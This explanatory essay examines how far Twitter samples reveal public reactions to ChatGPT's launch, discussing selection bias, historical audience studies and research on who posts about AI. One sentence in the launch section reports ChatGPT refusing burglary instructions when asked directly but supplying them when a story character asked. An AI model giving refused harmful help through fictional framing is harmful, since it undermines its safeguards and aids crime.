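# What Twitter samples can and cannot show about public reactions to new AI systems

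## What is public sensemaking, and why look for it on Twitter?

When a company releases a new AI system, many of the people who try it post online to show what it did, complain about it and argue over what it will change. Researchers collect these posts, often from Twitter (renamed X in July 2023), to study how the public is reacting. Much of this work concerns ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. The people who post don't represent the whole population, though, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

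Public sensemaking is how people work out together, in public, what a new event or technology means. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, gives an example. On 10 December 2022, a Twitter user described publishing a children's book they had made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. The post spread widely, and many writers, editors and art directors objected to it, on grounds that ranged from ethics to the worth of creative work. The facts were simple, but people argued over whether the user had found a charming use for a new tool or had shown authors how little their work might soon be worth.

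People depend on arguments like this one because they know most new technologies only second-hand. Much of what they want to know about AI, such as whether they will lose their job to it or whether their children will still learn to write, lies in the future or happens to strangers, so they can't find out by using it themselves. Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that public discussion is therefore crucial to how people come to understand and judge AI. If so, those who speak first may have a disproportionate influence. Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022) studied 10,732 tweets from ChatGPT's first users in *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, partly because early adopters' opinions can shape how everyone else sees a product. The idea is plausible, but tweets are weak evidence for it because they record what people wrote, not what silent readers came to believe.

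Scholars also disagree about what this discussion accomplishes. In the tradition of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, public discussion is a way of exchanging reasons and, ideally, reaching a shared judgement. Other writers stress the sense of belonging to one society that people get from following a major event together. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who studied media coverage of nuclear power, saw discussion as a contest in which groups with something to gain or lose promote their own interpretations of events. Rauchfleisch and colleagues side with Gamson and Modigliani. They see Twitter mainly as a place where people display interests and values they already hold, so who takes part matters as much as what they write.

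### Focusing events and media events

Arguments about a technology tend to break out around particular events. Researchers describe these events with two borrowed concepts, one from disaster research and the other from television studies.

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term *focusing event* in 1984 for something that pushes a neglected problem onto the government's agenda. His version was loose, covering crises and disasters but also "a powerful symbol that catches on" (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). Birkland wanted something he could measure for *After Disaster* (1997), his study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually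 the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska fits well. It broke a long legislative deadlock and led to the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland spoke of *potential* focusing events because many disasters change nothing and nobody can tell in advance which ones will lead to change.

*Media Events* (Dayan and Katz, 1992) is about ceremonies such as the moon landing, the wedding of Prince Charles and Lady Diana, and the 1960 debates between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon. Organisers outside television usually plan these occasions and advertise them beforehand. Broadcasters clear their schedules to carry them live, journalists drop their usual critical tone, and people tell one another that they have to watch. Dayan and Katz deliberately left out shocks, so they counted Kennedy's funeral as a media event but not his assassination. In *‘No More Peace!’*, Katz and Liebes (2007)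 conceded that live coverage of disaster, terror and war was pushing ceremonies aside. They still treated these events as distinct from ceremonies, because ceremonies have organisers who control them.

Writers on technology have since used both terms more loosely. Rauchfleisch and colleagues in effect define a focusing event as any sudden or staged event that draws wide attention to an issue and starts a public argument about it. By this definition, a product launch can qualify just as an oil spill can, and their precedents include the keynotes at which Steve Jobs presented Apple's new devices.

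### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI put ChatGPT on a public web page and let people use it for free. Developers had more often released earlier language models through technical papers or as services for programmers. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) called the release a "research preview", asked users for feedback and listed the chatbot's failings, including that it sometimes gave plausible-sounding but wrong answers. It also ran a feedback contest offering up to $500 in credit for its paid services.

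People tested ChatGPT where others could see the results. Two days after its release, Bloomberg's *This AI Chatbot Is Blowing People’s Minds. Here’s What It’s Been Writing* (2022) described Twitter users sharing its historical arguments and poems about cryptocurrency. According to Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*, screenshots of its output dominated the Twitter timeline over the first weekend, and by Sunday night OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reporting more than a million users.

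People shared ChatGPT's failures as well as its successes. A newsletter article from the time, *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, included examples of both. In one, a touching letter, Santa Claus admitted to a child that he was a fake. Another gave burglary instructions, which ChatGPT had refused to provide when a user asked directly but supplied when a character in a story asked. Moderators at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because they could not keep up with the misleading ones. Discussion soon turned from what the chatbot could do to its implications. Within the first week, according to the BBC's *ChatGPT*, some users were wondering whether it might replace Google, and others whether journalists' jobs were at risk.

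Lopez (2022), in *A Smarter Robot*, quoted the technology columnist Kevin Roose, who described this as the moment when "a technology people had heard about finally became real to them". But a million users is only about one in five thousand of the world's internet users. Nearly everyone else who heard of ChatGPT that week must have met it through the news or somebody's screenshot, and users presumably chose their screenshots because the output was startlingly good or bad.

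OpenAI staged the launch of ChatGPT less carefully than Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest. They describe it as a media event in Dayan and Katz's classical sense, carefully staged to create a spectacle. But Altman's announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces in a blog post and calls "low key" (Willison, 2025), introduced ChatGPT as "an early demo". Willison (2023) also quotes a report that many OpenAI employees did not know the launch had happened. Some who did know had started a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

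The reception also did not look much like a ceremony. No live broadcast displaced regular programs, and many users tried to make the system fail rather than treating it with reverence. Dayan and Katz held that every element of their definition is necessary, so by their definition the launch was not a media event. Birkland's definition fits better than one might expect, because the launch was sudden and suggested harms that could fall on a definable community, people who write for a living, even if few had yet suffered any. OpenAI staged the event only in the limited sense that it chose the day, made access free and asked for reactions. Users supplied the spectacle, and nobody had chosen who those users would be.

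### Why researchers turned to Twitter

Tweets are a form of *digital trace data*, records that people leave when they use an online service rather than when a researcher asks them questions. This is a large advantage for studying a launch whose success surprised even the system's makers, because a survey team has to write questions, find respondents and wait for answers, and by then people have to recall their first reactions. Tweets from 30 November were still available a week later. Rauchfleisch and colleagues searched for tweets from the first few days, and from 7 December they captured new ones as users posted them.

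Most Twitter accounts were public, whereas much of the talk on Facebook or WhatsApp goes on among friends, where researchers can't see it. Every tweet also has an exact timestamp, so Rauchfleisch and colleagues could count, in seconds, how long after the launch each user first mentioned ChatGPT. Users also often give a job and a place in their profiles. Many profiles lack these details, so the researchers could assign a country to only 45% of the 1.6 million users and an occupation to 31%. That 31% is still almost half a million people, far more than any survey about a chatbot is likely to include.

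Twitter also gave approved academics free access to its archive from 2021, through an application programming interface (API) that let computer programs request posts in bulk. ChatGPT launched shortly before Twitter ended this free access in 2023, under its new owner, Elon Musk. The new prices were beyond most university budgets.

### Two questions for the same tweets

Researchers use tweets about AI to find out what people in general think of it. For example, Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, analysed tweets from December 2022 to June 2023, found the overall sentiment largely neutral to positive, and presented this as insight into "the public perception of ChatGPT". Researchers also use tweets to study the people who speak up, including who they are, how they argue, when they join in, and what they praise or fear. Haque and colleagues came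 closer to this by studying only early adopters. Titles and abstracts are a poor guide to which of these questions a study can answer, because "the public" may mean everybody or only those who speak in public.

The *population* is the whole group that a researcher wants to know about. In an imaginary town, it might be the 10,000 adults, of whom 500 are programmers. If 80% of the programmers and 40% of the other adults like a new chatbot, then 4,200 adults like it, or 42% of the population. A *sample* is the part of the population that the researcher observes. In a *probability survey*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. For example, the researcher might draw 500 names at random from a register of the town's adults, which gives each adult a one-in-twenty chance. If everyone selected answers (in real surveys many people refuse), the result will be within about four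 percentage points of 42% in 95% of such samples.

The researcher could read Twitter instead. Programmers are keen to discuss the chatbot, and 200 of them post about it, compared with only 190 of the other 9,500 adults. If the posters hold the same views as the rest of their group, 160 programmers and 76 others post something favourable, which is 236 out of 390, or 61%. Even with sincere posts and a correct count, this figure is 19 points too high, because programmers are more likely both to like the chatbot and to post about it. This is *selection bias*, which is error that arises because the people in a sample differ from the population on the thing that the researcher is measuring. More data would not remove the error. A town ten times the size, with the same habits, would produce 3,900 posters and the same 61%.

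If the researcher instead wants to know how the argument on Twitter went, the 390 posters are the whole population, and 61% is the correct figure for how many of them were favourable. The probability survey would be of little use for this, because only about 20 of its 500 respondents would have posted anything.

Adrian Rauchfleisch, Joshua Philip Suarez, Nikka Marie Sales and Andreas Jungherr studied who took part in the public argument about ChatGPT, when they joined it, and what stance their posts took (favourable, neutral or unfavourable). Their ChatGPT launch study, published in *Telematics and Informatics* in 2025, covers 3,793,601 tweets from 1,606,270 users over the nine weeks from 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023. The researchers accept that Twitter's users do not represent the general population, but they call the skew a strength because it brings forward the people most invested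 in the technology. Most survey researchers treat the same skew as a defect. The disagreement is partly about which question a study is meant to answer. The launch study leaves some doubt about this, because its data come from people who chose to speak, while its subtitle refers to "how societies make sense of technological change". The researchers recommend that later studies use surveys to check the findings on a more representative sample.

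## What did studies of televised debates and other events establish?

Rauchfleisch and colleagues defend their use of Twitter partly by citing earlier research that used tweets to follow how people made sense of televised election debates and Apple's product presentations. That research continued a practice from the early years of television of studying an event through its audience's reactions. Researchers at that time could easily see what a station broadcast, but they had to stand next to people or interview them afterwards to learn how they interpreted it.

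### One parade, two viewpoints

In April 1951, President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur from his command in the Korean War. Many Americans were indignant, and cities across the country held receptions in the general's honour. The sociologists Kurt Lang and Gladys Engel Lang had three days and no money to prepare a study of his visit to Chicago. They recruited graduate students in the social sciences as volunteers, and 31 observers took part, including the Langs. Most of the reports came from the crowd, but some observers monitored the television broadcast.

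The television coverage and the observers' reports described the MacArthur parade very differently. In the Langs' paper, reprinted in Schramm's *Mass Communications* (1960), a television announcer at one street corner spoke of the "most enthusiastic crowd ever in our city" and said the whole city seemed to be marching behind MacArthur. An observer near the same corner saw people strain for a glimpse of him, shrug and ask one another what to do next. The Langs also classified all the evidence the observers had recorded about why people came. Only 9% of it pointed to active hero worship, while 48% pointed to an interest in seeing MacArthur and 43% to a passive interest in the spectacle. Public transport carried only slightly more passengers than usual, and street vendors complained of unsold goods.

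The choice of pictures explains part of the difference. At Soldier Field, the stadium where MacArthur spoke that evening, one observer could see both the crowd and the television picture. The camera followed the general's car and showed the rows nearest to it, where people cheered. It left out large sections of empty seats, and viewers couldn't tell that the cheering stopped as soon as the car had passed. The camera also changed how people in the crowd behaved. Many waved and shouted when it pointed at them, which the Langs called a reciprocal effect.

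The Langs concluded that television had spread an impression of overwhelming public support for MacArthur, which politicians and other media then took up. The evidence for this "landslide effect" is weaker than the evidence about the parade itself, because the Langs did not survey people who had watched at home and conceded that they had no independent check on how the broadcast affected viewers. But they showed that the visible reaction to an event can differ greatly from the reaction of the people who were there. In a later book, which also covered the 1952 party conventions, they found that the major networks often gave markedly different impressions of the same event.

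People who posted ChatGPT's answers in its first week were watching the system and also choosing which of its answers others saw. Some presumably wrote their prompts with an audience in mind, much as people in Chicago waved at the camera. In Chicago, observers in the street could report what the broadcast left out, but a researcher who collects posts has no such reports of what users left out.

### Asking the viewers

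In 1960, researchers surveyed the audience directly when John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon held the first televised debates between US presidential candidates. About 70 million people watched the first debate, according to History News Network's *Did the 1960 Presidential Debates Really Matter?* (2010), and researchers carried out more than thirty surveys around the series. One of them, *The Charleston Study* (Rider, 1963), examined how the debates affected a randomly selected audience in an Illinois town. Elihu Katz and Jacob Feldman reviewed all the surveys in *The Debates in the Light of Research* (1962).

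Katz and Feldman found that the debates mainly strengthened people's commitment to the party and candidate they already favoured. Most respondents thought Kennedy had won the first debate and Nixon the third, but relatively few said they had changed their minds about how to vote. Gallup polls had Nixon one percentage point ahead in the week before the first debate and Kennedy three points ahead in the week after, but the two were almost level again by the eve of the election. People could evidently judge that a candidate had performed badly and still intend to vote for him. This matters for tweets because people posting during a debate are much more likely to judge the performance than to report a change in their vote.

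So little changed for two likely reasons. First, most viewers had already chosen a candidate, and undecided people tended to be less interested in the election and so less likely to watch. Second, viewers relied on conversations with relatives, friends and colleagues, because the networks returned to regular programmes after each debate without instant analysis and newspapers mostly avoided naming a winner. A study by Paul Deutschmann of Michigan State University, which History News Network also describes, suggested that some of Nixon's supporters wavered after his poor first performance, and that conversations with like-minded people then restored their intention to vote for him.

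In 1960, conversations about the Kennedy-Nixon debates left no record, so researchers could learn about them only by asking people. Twitter later had the advantage of making some of this talk visible as it happened. But unlike a collection of tweets, surveys could include people who watched and said nothing, and researchers could ask the same person about their vote before and after the debates.

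No poll taken just after the first debate between Kennedy and Nixon set out to measure how radio listeners reacted. According to a well-known story, they thought Nixon had won, while television viewers preferred Kennedy. The media historian W. Joseph Campbell calls this a myth. The story may be true, but the evidence for it is too thin and anecdotal to establish it.

### Nuclear power in the news and in the polls

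William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied a much longer argument in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They analysed television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from 1945 onwards, and used their findings to interpret decades of opinion polls. They sorted the coverage into "packages", each a set of arguments and images around one idea of what the issue is about. In the progress package, nuclear power is a tool for economic growth and its opponents are afraid of change. In the runaway package, people have released a force they can no longer control.

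People can interpret an accident very differently depending on which packages are in circulation. When part of a reactor core melted near Detroit in 1966, the progress package had few competitors, and the media gave the accident little attention. By the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, competing packages were well established, and stories about loss of control and unaccountable companies dominated the coverage. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* gives the example of a *Time* cover with an ominous picture of the plant and the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". This partly explains Birkland's point that many disasters change nothing, since people need an available interpretation of an event before they can argue about it.

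Gamson and Modigliani treated media discourse and public opinion as two parallel systems in which people construct meaning. The systems affect each other, but neither is simply a copy of the other. Journalists respond to the public mood, and their readers use the news alongside their own experience and what they hear from friends. Polls showed that support for nuclear power had begun to fall before Three Mile Island and recovered somewhat after the publicity passed, and someone who had only the headlines of 1979 would probably have misjudged both changes.

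Tweets don't fit neatly into either system. Ordinary people write many of them, but for a public audience and often in reply to what others have just posted. In these respects a tweet is more like a newspaper column than an answer to a pollster. Rauchfleisch and colleagues adopt Gamson and Modigliani's view of public argument, but they don't compare that argument with surveys of people who had no part in it, as Gamson and Modigliani did.

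### Viewers start to tweet

Barack Obama and John McCain held their first presidential debate in September 2008. Current TV, a small American channel, invited viewers to tweet about it and showed some of their posts on screen during the broadcast. For *Tweet the Debates* (2009), David Ayman Shamma, Lyndon Kennedy and Elizabeth Churchill collected 3,238 tweets that used one of a few debate hashtags, posted by 1,160 people.

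The researchers worked on multimedia and mainly wanted to know whether the tweets could help a computer make sense of the video. Changes in the number of tweets helped predict when the debate moved to a new topic, and the names that came up in users' conversations identified the main participants. The words in the tweets were a poorer guide to what the candidates were discussing, because most posts reacted to the debate rather than describing it.

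Nicholas Diakopoulos and Shamma then used the same debate to study the reactions themselves in *Characterizing Debate Performance via Aggregated Twitter Sentiment* (2010). They paid online workers to judge whether each tweet was positive, negative, mixed or something else, and plotted the results against the video. Negative tweets outnumbered positive ones, and the people tweeting preferred Obama to McCain. The method could also pick out moments when sentiment departed from its usual rhythm, and topics that divided the audience. Diakopoulos and Shamma presented it as a tool for journalists who wanted to see how a reaction had developed minute by minute.

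It is a good tool for that purpose. As a measure of what viewers in general thought, the sample is very small and very unusual. About 55 million people watched the debate, which is roughly 47,000 for each person in the data, and in 2008 few Americans outside technology and the media used Twitter. Some of those who did knew that their posts might appear on television, so the Langs' reciprocal effect was probably at work too. (The Pew Research Center later found that Twitter's verdict on political events, debates included, often differed from that of the polls.)

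British viewers did something similar a year later, when Nick Griffin, the leader of the far-right British National Party, appeared on *Question Time*, a weekly BBC programme on which politicians and other guests answer questions from a studio audience. The BBC's decision to invite him was controversial, and around eight million people watched. In *The Emerging Viewertariat and BBC Question Time* (2011), Nick Anstead and Ben O'Loughlin analysed the tweets that viewers posted during the programme. They coined the word "viewertariat" for people who use online services to interpret and debate a broadcast in public while they watch it. The rate of tweeting rose and fell with events in the studio, and users added information and commentary that the programme hadn't provided.

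Anstead and O'Loughlin's term "viewertariat" is useful because it distinguishes viewers who comment from the audience as a whole. These viewers are of interest whether or not they resemble the rest of the audience, because journalists and politicians may read and respond to their posts.

### The German precedent

For televised debates, Rauchfleisch and colleagues rely on a paper by one of their co-authors, which their ChatGPT launch study cites twice as an example of how tweets can reveal public sensemaking around debates. The paper, Jungherr's *The Logic of Political Coverage on Twitter* (2014), analysed messages about politics during the campaign for the 2009 German federal election. Its abstract covers the campaign as a whole and doesn't mention a debate. The central finding is that political tweets followed a "hybrid logic". Their timing and content sometimes followed the logic of traditional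 news coverage and sometimes a logic specific to political expression online.

*What Do Twitter Patterns around Elections Actually Tell Us?*, a set of notes on one of Jungherr's conference talks, describes how the sharing of political news on Twitter during that campaign grew towards election day and reflected key moments, including debates and state elections. Mentions of the leading candidates sometimes jumped, usually in response to something in the media and seldom because of a party-organised event. During major controversies, most of the activity came from a few episodes in which people shared videos or satirical images.

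So there is good evidence that Twitter users notice a debate and post about it. The launch study also needs their posts to reveal how people work out what an event means. A count of tweets can't show this, because a peak looks the same whether people are weighing up an argument or passing on a joke. The studies of the 2008 US debate and *Question Time* are a better precedent, because they related what viewers wrote to what was happening on screen.

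Jungherr's research on German elections also suggests that the most prominent Twitter users may not represent voters. Jürgens and Jungherr (2015), in *The Use of Twitter during the 2009 German National Election*, found that the most influential group in the Twitter campaign was the movement around the Pirate Party, a new party concerned mainly with internet freedom. The party won 2% of the vote. Established online activists and bloggers also had a strong position in the network, while traditional media, politicians and parties did not. In the talk, Jungherr attributed the Pirates' prominence to the kind of people who used Twitter in Germany at the time. He was sceptical of election forecasts based on tweets, and thought it would be more interesting to study which offline events prompt a reaction online.

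Jungherr, Schoen and Jürgens (2016) turned this into a general criticism in *The mediation of politics through Twitter*. They wrote that researchers increasingly use patterns in digital trace data as evidence about society but overlook that digital services are "mediators of social reality" rather than mirrors of it. On this view, a tweet count depends on the habits and interests of the people who post as well as on the event. The paper compared the picture of politics in tweets from the 2013 campaign with established measurements of political reality. Jungherr also co-wrote the launch study.

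A study of the 2013 German election campaign is a closer precedent for the launch study. On 1 September, Chancellor Angela Merkel and her challenger, Peer Steinbrück, debated for 90 minutes on five television stations. For *Personalization 2.0?*, Otto, Glogger and Maier (2019) collected tweets over the 40 days up to the election and analysed a random sample of 5,530 from before, during and after the debate. They found that the debate drew attention to individual politicians and away from issues, but that people rarely wrote about the candidates' personal qualities. Private citizens focused on the candidates more than journalists or politicians did.

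The way the researchers chose their tweets makes some of these results hard to interpret. They searched for four hashtags, two of which were the candidates' surnames, so they were bound to find many posts about the candidates. This affects the comparison over time less, because the hashtags stayed the same. But the sample contains about one and a half tweets per user, so few people can appear in it before, during and after the debate. The debate may have turned people's attention to the candidates, or it may have attracted users who were already interested in candidates.

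### Shootings, nanotechnology and Apple

*Whose Lives Matter?* (Zhang, Shah and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to American tweets about mass shootings from 2012 to 2014. It measured how much people expressed sympathy for the victims, called for gun control or defended gun rights, and tested which features of a shooting predicted each response. More victims, and especially more dead children, led to more sympathy and more calls for gun control. Shootings in public places led to more defence of gun rights. Users expressed less sympathy, and argued less about policy, when the victims were black.

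Because the researchers had many shootings to compare, they could examine how the reaction changed with the event. Twitter's users were no more representative than in other studies, but a bias that stays roughly constant across shootings distorts such a comparison less than it distorts an estimate of what Americans think. Someone who studies only the launch of ChatGPT can compare the people who responded to it, but not reactions to different events.

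*Tweeting Nano* (Runge, Yeo and colleagues, 2013) studied a topic rather than an event. The researchers used software to classify English-language tweets that expressed an opinion about nanotechnology over the twelve months from September 2010. About 41% were pessimistic, 32% neutral and 27% optimistic. Within the United States, tweets were more likely to come from states with a federally funded nanotechnology centre. With no launch or accident to attract outsiders, much of the discussion apparently came from places where people already worked on the subject. The researchers therefore treated their results as evidence about how influential voices online were presenting nanotechnology to others.

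The work closest in subject is by Carlo Lipizzi and colleagues on Apple, which the launch study cites alongside Jungherr's. *Towards Computational Discourse Analysis* (2016) proposes a way to analyse "backchannel" conversations, the talk among an audience during a presentation or broadcast. An Apple keynote suits this method well because it has a stage, a speaker and an announced starting time, and is over within a few hours. In these respects it is more like a televised debate than like the release of ChatGPT.

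### From a debate to a product launch

The launch of an AI system shares some features with a debate, including a definite beginning, which let Rauchfleisch and colleagues time each user's first tweet. Nobody could have tweeted about the chatbot by name much before the launch, so the data capture the public argument from its first hour. Studies of attitudes to AI in general have no such starting point.

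The competing interpretations are also as visible as they were in the argument over nuclear power. In the dispute over the children's book, for example, readers could see who answered whom. Surveys can measure how many people hold each view, but they rarely show those people arguing.

Viewers of a televised debate all see the same exchange, so a researcher can match a tweet posted at 9.41 with what a candidate said at 9.41. This kind of matching is harder with ChatGPT, because its users typed different things and received different answers. One person might have seen a working computer program and another a false statement about their own field. If two users disagree about ChatGPT, they may be judging the same thing differently or may have seen different things, and a researcher often can't tell which from their tweets.

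A debate also ends after an hour or two, even if people talk about it for days. The launch study covers nine weeks. The number of tweets fell around the middle of December and rose again in January, after news of Microsoft's interest in OpenAI and of a paid version of ChatGPT. A critical post from late January might therefore be a delayed reaction to the chatbot or an immediate reaction to a large company's plans for it. Researchers can handle this by treating the nine weeks as a series of smaller events, each with its own date, but the launch is then only the first of them.

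The audience for a debate is more or less complete once the broadcast begins, and most people who comment on it probably do so by the following day. Television ratings give the audience's size, though they often fail to show how much of the debates people watch, according to a white paper from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2016). ChatGPT's audience, by contrast, kept growing. Only about a fifth of the users in the launch study had joined the conversation after 12 days. Since 12 days is also about a fifth of the study period, people kept joining through December and January at much the same average rate as at the start.

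With a new AI system, it is also harder to find out what people thought beforehand. Pollsters could ask voters about Kennedy and Nixon before and after the first debate, and so tell whether it had strengthened their commitment or changed their minds. The public had no opinion of ChatGPT before its release on 30 November 2022. People did have views about AI and their own jobs, and a researcher can sometimes guess these from the occupation in a Twitter profile, but that is a poor substitute for an earlier answer to the same question.

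The launch study included only people who had tweeted about ChatGPT, 1.6 million in all. The researchers can show that users in jobs that call for programming skills tended to start tweeting about it earlier than others, but they can't tell what proportion of programmers did so at all, or whether that proportion was higher than among nurses or bus drivers.

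## Who ends up in a Twitter sample about AI?

A study of tweets includes someone's opinion of ChatGPT only if that person uses Twitter, posts there rather than only reading, and chooses to post about AI. The post must contain the researcher's search terms, and many analyses also require a profile that reveals a country or a job. At every step, the people who remain differ from those who drop out. National surveys give a good account of who uses Twitter and who posts there, but for the later steps, researchers depend mostly on what people choose to write about themselves.

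### Who uses the platform

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, a little over a fifth of American adults used Twitter. Pew Research Center surveys put the share at 23% in 2021 and 22% in 2023. By 2026, 18% used X, as Twitter had been renamed. Twitter was never one of the largest platforms. *Americans' Social Media Use* (Gottfried, 2024) reports that YouTube and Facebook were by far the most widely used in the 2023 survey.

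Pew's 2026 survey covered 5,511 adults and found large differences between groups.

| Characteristic | Share of US adults who use X, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Age | 31% at 18–29, 20% at 30–49, 17% at 50–64, 7% at 65 and over |
| Sex | 23% of men, 14% of women |
| Education | 14% with high school or less, 20% with some college, 22% of college graduates |
| Household income | 14% below $30,000, 17% at $30,000–69,999, 15% at $70,000–99,999, 24% at $100,000 or more |
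| Party (including those who lean towards it) | 20% of Republicans, 19% of Democrats |

Since there are about as many men as women, these figures imply that roughly 62% of American users are men. Pew Research Center's earlier report, *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019), surveyed 2,791 adult users and found a mix of men and women much like the country's. It also found that 60% of users identified with the Democratic Party or leaned towards it, compared with 52% of all adults, but this difference had gone by 2026. Graduates are still more likely than other people to use X. In the 2019 report, 42% of users had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 31% of adults.

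Early British data show a similar pattern. *The Digital Divide among Twitter Users and its Implications for Social Research* (Blank, 2016) compared Twitter users with people who used other social networks, people who used the internet but no social networks, and people who were offline. In the 2013 British data, 35% of Twitter users had a higher-education degree, compared with 27% of people on other social networks and 6% of people offline. About 21% of Twitter users had household incomes above £40,000, more than twice the share among users of other networks. American Twitter users were also younger and wealthier than other Americans in 2013, but hardly better educated than other internet users. Blank concluded that Twitter data are unsuitable for forecasting elections or learning the attitudes of large populations.

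Figures for one or two countries cover only part of a global sample. Of the tweets that Rauchfleisch and colleagues could assign to a country, 26.3% came from the United States, 7.8% from India, 6.5% each from Japan and the United Kingdom, and 5.4% from France. Twitter's reach varies widely between countries, partly because some governments censor it. Comparing two countries in the launch study therefore also means comparing two groups of people who were selected differently.

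### Who posts

Most people who use Twitter hardly ever post. In Pew's 2019 report, the median user tweeted twice a month, while the most active 10% wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults.

Women made up 65% of the tenth of Twitter users who posted most, compared with 48% of other users. These heavy posters were also about three times as likely to have tweeted about politics in the previous month (42% against 13%). But their party loyalties were almost identical to those of other users, and their opinions on race, immigration and gender differed only modestly. At that time, then, heavy posters seem to have affected which subjects people saw on Twitter more than they affected the balance of parties.

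McClain, Widjaya and colleagues (2021), in *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, matched survey answers with the accounts of about a thousand users. The most active quarter wrote 97% of the tweets. Only 14% of this group's tweets were original posts, while 49% were retweets of other people's posts and 33% were replies. In the wider survey, 64% of users said they came mostly to see what others were saying, and just 7% came mostly to express their own opinions. Far fewer users are missing from Twitter samples because their accounts are private than because they don't post, since 89% of the profiles the researchers checked were public.

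Because a few people post so much, it matters whether a researcher counts tweets or people. Rauchfleisch and colleagues classed 30.6% of the tweets in the launch study as favourable to ChatGPT, a figure that counts someone who posted fifty times fifty times. A few people could have posted hundreds of times while most posted once, even though the average was only 2.4 tweets per user over the nine weeks.

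The political balance among posters has since changed a great deal. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) compares two election years using the American National Election Studies, a long-running probability survey of US citizens. The survey asked people how they had voted and how often they posted about politics. Törnberg converted each posting frequency into an approximate number of posts, from 0 for "never" to 20 for several times a day, and weighted each voter by that number. On this measure, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points on Twitter in 2020. By 2024 Republicans were slightly ahead, a swing of about 50 points.

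If each user counts once, however, Democrats still had a small lead in 2024. Many of them kept visiting X but posted much less. The published version, *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use* (2026), adds that visits and posts on X fell to nearly half their 2020 levels, mainly because Democrats became less active. A survey of who has an account would not have shown most of this change.

The direction of the swing is more certain than its size. Respondents estimated their own posting, the conversion of their answers into numbers is rough, and the result depends heavily on the few people who post very often. The question was also about political posts, and someone who stopped arguing about elections may have kept posting about chatbots. Musk bought Twitter about a month before ChatGPT launched, so the people posting in the launch study were probably more like those of 2020 than those of 2024. Neither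 survey describes them exactly.

### Who posts about AI

Some users had more reason than others to post about the new AI systems. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) tried to measure which occupations were over-represented. They collected English tweets from January 2019 to March 2023 that named any of eleven systems for generating text, images or code, including ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Cleaning left about 3.1 million tweets from 1.1 million users. They then searched these users' profiles for 30 common occupations, and did the same for the users who posted a random 1% of English tweets.

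Miyazaki and colleagues divided each occupation's share of the people posting about AI by its share of the people in the random sample. If teachers made up 2% of the first group and 1% of the second, their ratio would be 2. Of the 30 occupations, only live-video streamers had a ratio below 1. Data scientists were over-represented, as one would expect, but so were lawyers, salespeople, traders and teachers. They concluded that generative AI had interested people in a wide range of occupations.

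If almost every listed occupation was over-represented in the sample, people with no listed occupation must have been under-represented. So the result also shows that people who named one of these jobs in their profile were more likely to post about AI than people who named none, perhaps because they use Twitter more for work.

The random sample also consists of people who post on Twitter, so it doesn't represent the workforce. If data scientists were five times as common among people who post on Twitter as in the population, and twice as common among people who post about AI as in the random sample, they would be ten times as common among people who post about AI as in the population. Miyazaki and colleagues' method measures only what the subject of AI adds to Twitter's existing skew, not the total skew.

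Opinions also differed by occupation. Miyazaki and colleagues gave each tweet a sentiment score from −1 to +1 and averaged the scores for each user, so that prolific posters would not dominate. They then compared each occupation's tweets about AI with its usual tone. Most occupations were more positive about AI than about other subjects, especially product managers, data scientists, scientists, traders and lawyers. Illustrators were the most negative by a wide margin, and streamers, artists and writers were also comparatively negative. Illustrators and artists objected mainly to image generators being trained on their work without consent.

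Miyazaki and colleagues found that occupations that overlap more with AI tended to be more positive about it. On a survey-based measure of this exposure, the correlation was 0.71, but without the illustrators it fell to 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant. On another measure, which compares job descriptions with patents, the correlation was weak even with the illustrators included (0.26). These correlations are based on few occupations, so they are poor evidence that exposure makes people favourable, but they suggest that having a stake in AI can make people either enthusiastic or hostile.

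People in different occupations have different views of AI, so the percentage of favourable posts depends on whose posts are in the sample, as it did with the programmers in the imaginary town.

Koonchanok, Pan and Jang also examined the occupations of people who tweeted with the hashtag #ChatGPT. People in arts and entertainment wrote the most tweets, 13.4% of the collection, followed by people in management with 9.2%. Computing and mathematics had 8.8%, as did business and finance. These are shares of all tweets, including the 39.6% for which the researchers could find no occupation. Arts and entertainment accounts for 22% of the tweets with a known occupation.

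People also tended to write about their own field. Education was the most popular topic among academics and students, cybersecurity among people in computing, and cryptocurrency among people in business and finance. Koonchanok and colleagues did not compare the tweets they studied with a random sample, so it is unclear whether the arts and entertainment group, which includes writers and journalists, was unusually interested in ChatGPT or is simply large on Twitter.

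Rauchfleisch and colleagues used much finer categories. They attributed 14.3% of tweets to computer programmers, 11.2% to general and operations managers, and 8.7% to graphic designers. These must be percentages of the 37% of tweets with an identified occupation, because as percentages of all tweets they would add up to 34.2% and leave less than 3% for the more than 560 other occupations in the data. The researchers could therefore attribute about 5% of all 3.8 million tweets to programmers, 4% to managers and 3% to graphic designers.

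These results are compatible with Koonchanok and colleagues' finding that arts and entertainment came first. Both teams started from the official US classification of occupations, which puts graphic designers, writers and editors in the same broad group. That group can come first even if programmers outnumber each occupation within it. The "managers" in both studies probably include many self-described founders or entrepreneurs, who may have had something to sell.

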